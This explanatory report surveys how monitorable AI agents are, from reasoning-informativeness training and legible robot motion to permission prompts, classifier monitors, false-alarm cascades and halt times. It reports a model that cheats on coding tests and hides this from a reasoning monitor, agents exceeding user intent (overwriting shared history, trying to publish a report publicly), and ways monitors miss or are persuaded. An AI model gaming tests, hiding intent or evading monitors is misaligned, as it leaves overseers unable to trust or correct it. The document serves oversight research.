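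The cause is unknown. Every Pythia model with 24 layers also has 16 attention heads, so comparing them can't separate the effects of layers and heads. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width, but scored 0.313 and 0.093, so shape isn't the whole explanation. Carmichael suggests measuring observability before choosing a model to deploy, and training models to preserve useful signals, but did not test such training, so its trade-offs are also unknown.

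The practical benefit was small in these tests. When the GPT-2 probe flagged 20% of tokens, the errors that it caught and a confidence monitor missed made up 14.9% of all errors. Random flagging would have given 13.0%. The advantage was larger when the probe flagged fewer tokens. On questions designed to elicit plausible falsehoods, the probe did little or no better than chance.

The study also measures errors on single tokens, not intentions, so it is an open question whether training erases signals about plans in the same way.

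### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers can also train a model to write more useful reasoning. Bakker and Anwar reward mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt. The model makes n attempts at the same prompt x. For attempt i, with reasoning z_i and output o_i, the reward is

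r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

Here |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens, and π is the probability the model gives to an output. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts.

Suppose a coding agent makes two attempts and deletes a failing test in one of them. If the deletion has a probability of 0.8 after that attempt's reasoning and 0.2 after the other's, the average is 0.5. With the deletion treated as a single token, the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the reasoning in both attempts is so vague that the probability is 0.5 after either, the reward is zero.

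The most informative quarter of the attempts all receive the same reward, so the training concentrates on the rest. A penalty limits how far the model can change which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward with a private code, such as writing "check the logs" before every deletion.

In one experiment, Bakker and Anwar started with a small model that had learned to pass visible coding tests by cheating and to hide the cheating from a monitor that read its reasoning. The table shows the effects of the new training.

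| | Before | Reward only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Runs that solved the task properly | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating runs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Other runs that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

The monitor caught many more of the remaining cheats, but it still missed most of them. Much of the improvement came from the model cheating less, because it now wrote reasoning that led to correct code. This is welcome, but it means training for readability also changes what an agent does. The reward doesn't distinguish a model that has revealed its old strategy from one that has replaced it.

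The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors read only the beginning of the reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. After training, the monitors' balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. It rose at almost every point in the reasoning that Bakker and Anwar tested, so the method could help a supervisor who has to act before the model finishes.

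The most obvious drawback is longer reasoning. On a set of ethical questions, the average length grew from 33 sentences to 61, while the passages that measurably affected the answer became sparser. When Bakker and Anwar started with a model that had learned to reason briefly, training recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On harder mathematics problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

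In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose training a model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict. This would limit how much the model can work out without writing it down, and they expect it to make the model's written reasoning longer.

### Moving in a way that reveals the goal

A robot can also make its goal easier to infer by choosing how it moves. Anca Dragan and other roboticists studied such legible motion in 2013. Observer-aware planning, which Lepers and colleagues extend to observers who can't see everything, turns the idea into a calculation. The robot uses inverse planning to estimate what an observer would believe about its goal after each possible action, then chooses actions that keep this total low:

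Σ_t ‖β_t − β*‖

β_t lists the probabilities that the observer gives to the possible goals at step t, and β* gives the true goal a probability of 1. With two goals, the distance between them is 0.71 when the observer has no idea which is right, and 0.14 when the observer is 90% sure of the true one. Revealing the goal early keeps the distance small on every later step.

Suppose a robot enters a hall with its charging dock 10 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right, and a stairwell 10 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left. The straight path to the dock is 10.8 metres long, but after moving 2 metres forward, the robot would be only 0.8 metres to the right of where it started. If it first heads for a point 2 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, the path is 11.1 metres, about 3% longer, and the robot's goal is much clearer. Moving 4 metres sideways before turning toward the dock would make the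 goal clearer still, but the path would be 14 metres, or 30% longer.

The formula doesn't directly penalize distance. Once the observer is certain of the goal, further steps add almost nothing to the total, so a designer who cares about time has to add a penalty for each step. Legible movement can also be harder to predict. Someone who already knows the robot is going to the dock would expect a straight line and might wonder why it was swinging to the right.

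All this depends on the robot having a good model of the observer. It also requires a known goal to put into the formula. Designers could train a network to move in ways that reveal the goal they gave it, but the network may have learned a different goal, as happened in the CoinRun experiments.

### Properties that nobody measured

A network optimised to be readable may be readable only in the ways its developers measured. In leakage, for example, a concept bottleneck scores its named concepts accurately while relying on something else. Margeloiu (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

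The reward for informative reasoning avoids choosing a property in advance, but it still can't guarantee that every property becomes easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues explain why in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats. The information that the reasoning gives about the output then has two parts:

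I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is about the property, and the second is about everything else in the output. Training could raise the total by making a coding agent list every function it plans to write, without revealing any more about whether it will cheat. Training may also remove information about the output, which is the only way a property could become harder to monitor.

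The results on harmful requests are encouraging because monitors became better at predicting whether a model would behave safely, even though Bakker and Anwar's training used no labels for safe or unsafe behaviour. But they trained each model on the same kind of requests they tested it on, and their cheating and deceptive models had been deliberately made that way by researchers. They leave open whether the gains would survive further training.

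Later training could undo gains in readability even if developers never grade the model's reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen when developers reward only safe-looking outputs. The model may generalise from producing safe-looking outputs to producing safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning.

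Developers can look for this problem by having one team train the model and a second team choose properties that the first had not considered. The second team would then compare how well monitors predict those properties before and after training. This would catch some losses, but only for the properties that the second team thought of.

When a decision tree controls an agent, the tree is the whole policy, so someone with a new question can check the tree itself. Bastani and colleagues did this when they looked for a way to make their tree lose at Pong. Nobody has yet made a language-model agent that people can check this way.

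## Whether people can use the signals to intervene in time

Most tests of these signals used a program as the supervisor and did not check what a person would have done with the same information. Experiments with people began well before language models could act as agents, and many were about displays for supervising unmanned vehicles.

### Supervising unmanned vehicles

Several of these experiments use a model of transparency by Jessie Chen and colleagues, which sorts what a display can show into three levels. Suppose an agent recommends sending a drone to search a harbour. A level 1 display shows the plan to send drone 2 to the north pier. Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning, for example that drone 2 is the nearest with an infrared camera. Level 3 adds what the agent predicts will happen and how uncertain that prediction is, for example that the drone will arrive in six minutes but a strong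 wind could delay it.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle through missions. For each mission, an agent recommended two plans and marked one as its first choice. Outside information, such as intelligence reports, made that choice wrong in three out of eight missions.

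Someone who accepted every first choice would have been right five times out of eight without catching any errors, so it matters whether a display improves correct acceptance, correct rejection or both. Participants did better on both as the display showed more levels, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) summarises two studies based on Chen's model. More transparency helped people perform better and match their trust to what the agent could do, again without necessarily adding to their workload. Trust rose with transparency up to a point, but showing uncertainty did not raise it further. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a similar interface. Showing uncertainty seemed to make it less usable, but people performed better and relied more on its key parts. A developer who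 judged the interface only by its usability might have removed information that helped people.

The agents in these studies used explicit logic, so the display could show the actual reasons for a recommendation. The results are good evidence that people can use an accurate explanation to catch an agent's mistakes. With a language model, both the plan and the explanation may be wrong, and these experiments did not test that case.

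### Approving a language model's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers examined how people's involvement in each stage affected their trust in the agent and the results. The agent could work well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But a plan that only seemed plausible could easily mislead people about how far to trust the agent.

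A plan for paying a bill could list sensible steps in a sensible order and still name the wrong account. To catch the mistake, a user has to compare that account with the one on the bill, and a well-written plan gives them no particular reason to do so. They get a second chance during execution, when a payment request shows the account and the amount together and they can still refuse it.

In ordinary use, people reject plans much more often than individual commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan for approval and can also ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. These figures don't measure how well people judge plans or commands. A user may reject a sound plan because they want something different, and most of the commands are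 probably safe to approve.

### Catching a planted command

To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier, a model that judges a command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

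The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The other 110 commands got past both.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

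Paid testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than developers whose own files are at risk, so the 13.6% may be too low for real work. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each reviewer would have stopped, and Anthropic published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

Anthropic's data from real sessions support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

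Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

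People seem to stop approving every step and watch the run, stepping in when something looks wrong. Part of the change may just be people adjusting the default settings to their taste. The counts of interruptions don't show how many came before any damage.

### When almost every alarm is false

The earlier example of an agent that takes 10,000 steps a day produced mostly false alarms, and the problem gets worse as harm becomes rarer. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A signal detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

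harmful actions flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

harmless actions flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alerts that are real = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A supervisor would have to open about 112 alerts for each real one. At two minutes each, reading every alert would take 336 hours. A supervisor who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time, and so would learn to stop reading them.

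Even if the signal caught all 100 harmful actions, still only about 1% of the alerts would be real. For half of the alerts to be real at the original detection rate, the signal could wrongly flag only about 90 of the 999,900 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.009%. Many of the probe tests described earlier allowed a rate of 1% or more.

### Models that review the alarms

Developers therefore have other models check the signals before a person responds. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal use that starts with activation probes, then uses a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before people respond.

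The table continues the example with two invented stages. The reviewing model passes on 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones. An investigating agent then passes on 90% of the remaining real alerts and 10% of the remaining false ones.

| After this stage | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Reviewing model | 81 | 200 | 29% |
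| Investigating agent | 73 | 20 | 78% |

A person could now read all the alerts in about three hours. But 27 harmful actions would never reach them, compared with ten if they read every alert from the original signal. Harmful and harmless actions are also harder to tell apart in the later stages, because the only harmless actions left are those the signal flagged as suspicious.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for a real system with the same trade-off. Built-in rules allow routine actions such as reading files. For other actions, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If it blocks an action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the second review cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what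 the user wanted, the second review raised the share of cases missed from 6.6% to 17%.

If those final rates applied to the 1,000,000 actions in the example, the system would stop 83 harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be justified. Anthropic makes this tolerable by sending most blocks back to the agent with the reason. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The system asks the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

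In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes. The reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had not mentioned.

Ordinary failure can also look like misconduct. A coding agent whose program doesn't work may have tried to cheat, or may just have failed. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested how well three language models, used as monitors, could tell the two apart, and found that a more capable monitor did better. One of the study's targets allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures, or 200 in every 1,000.

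### Seeing the agent through another model

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that one frontier agent now typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. A person relying on the monitor mostly sees its conclusions about the agent. Those conclusions depend on what evidence the monitor received and on whether the agent could influence how the monitor interpreted it.

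Anthropic's reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its developers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve an action. They also removed tool outputs, because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. Restoring both the explanations and the outputs made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked some that users had clearly requested.

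This leaves the reviewer unable to tell, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The reviewer also can't catch an agent whose actions look innocent but whose reasoning reveals a bad intention. Monitors that read the reasoning can catch that agent, but *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that they can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. METR's investigators had models read transcripts for them and found that a monitor can also adopt the agent's interpretation of events.

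A monitor's verdict may be enough to stop an action without helping the supervisor predict the next one. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user for instructions. A user who saw only "blocked, possible data leak" would know that something was wrong. If the display also showed the failed upload, the user could see that the agent was still trying to deliver the report, and could give it a safe destination.

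Someone also has to check the monitor, and random sampling is a poor way to find rare misses. In the example, the original signal leaves 989,911 actions unflagged, ten of which are harmful. A person who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. Developers therefore test monitors on known cases. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic.

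Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did something similar for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve its classifier, and the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic never saw.

### Seconds, hours and thousands of agents

How much a person can do with a signal depends on how quickly the agent acts. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour reaches an obstacle 100 metres ahead in 3.6 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed, the driver could read about 14 words in that time, but would then have no time to brake. A written explanation is therefore no use in an emergency. A line showing the path the car intends to take would be quicker to understand, but it would help only if the driver was already watching.

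Someone supervising one coding agent can have much more time, because the surrounding program can hold a command until they answer, but their attention is limited. If the agent asks 200 questions a day, considering each one properly for 30 seconds takes an hour and 40 minutes, while approving each by reflex in two seconds takes less than seven minutes. Making one careful decision at the start fits this kind of work better, as long as the program also asks again before the few steps that nobody can undo.

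Supervision also gets harder as the number of agents grows. In one experiment with simulated unmanned vehicles and ships, more agents increased people's mental workload and left them less aware of the situation. A team responsible for thousands of agents can't follow each one, so it has to rely on alerts, and by the time someone reads an alert, the agent may have already taken further actions.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, a monitor OpenAI was using in March 2026 reviewed each coding session within 30 minutes of its completion. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts for human review. Like other summaries of finished runs, a review after the session ends comes too late to change it.

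Once someone decides to intervene, stopping the agents takes time too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. If a job runs 2,000 agents and each acts every ten seconds, they could take about 7,000 more actions before they stop. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring can trigger either human review or automated safeguards. At this scale, an automated safeguard has to hold a dangerous action until a person decides whether to release it.

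### Displays that make people too trusting

Some evidence suggests that a clear plan or a fluent explanation may persuade people that an agent is reliable without helping them notice when it is wrong. In one study of displays for soldiers, trust rose in one group during the experiment, but understanding of the situation did not differ significantly between groups. The interface mentioned earlier that set out an agent's assumptions also raised people's confidence without meaningfully improving their accuracy. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, plausible plans similarly misled people.

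The vehicle studies provide the best evidence on the other side. People rejected more of the wrong recommendations with the displays tested by Mercado and colleagues, whereas they would have accepted more if the displays had only made them more trusting. The summary of the two studies based on Chen's model also found that transparency helped people trust the agent appropriately.

Another pair of experiments gave mixed results. In the first, seeing an agent's reasoning made people less complacent, but adding information that made the situation ambiguous made them more complacent, lowered performance and made their trust less accurate. In the second, where people had more information about their surroundings, seeing the reasoning made little difference to complacency, and differences between individuals may have mattered more.

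One likely reason for the disagreement is that some people had more information to check the explanation against than others. Mercado and colleagues' participants could have information that the agent's recommendation didn't reflect. If they knew from an intelligence report that the north pier was closed, an explanation based on the shortest route would show them that the agent had missed the closure. A developer using a coding agent may know too little about the code to check the agent's explanation. A display can supply some of the missing evidence, for example by showing the account number in a payment request next to the one on the bill.

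Researchers could test this directly for language-model agents by planting errors in some of the agents' plans and varying whether the explanations displayed with them were accurate or only plausible. People would approve or reject each plan within a realistic time limit. A useful display would lead them to approve more of the sound plans and reject more of the faulty ones. If they approved more of both, the display would only have made them more trusting.
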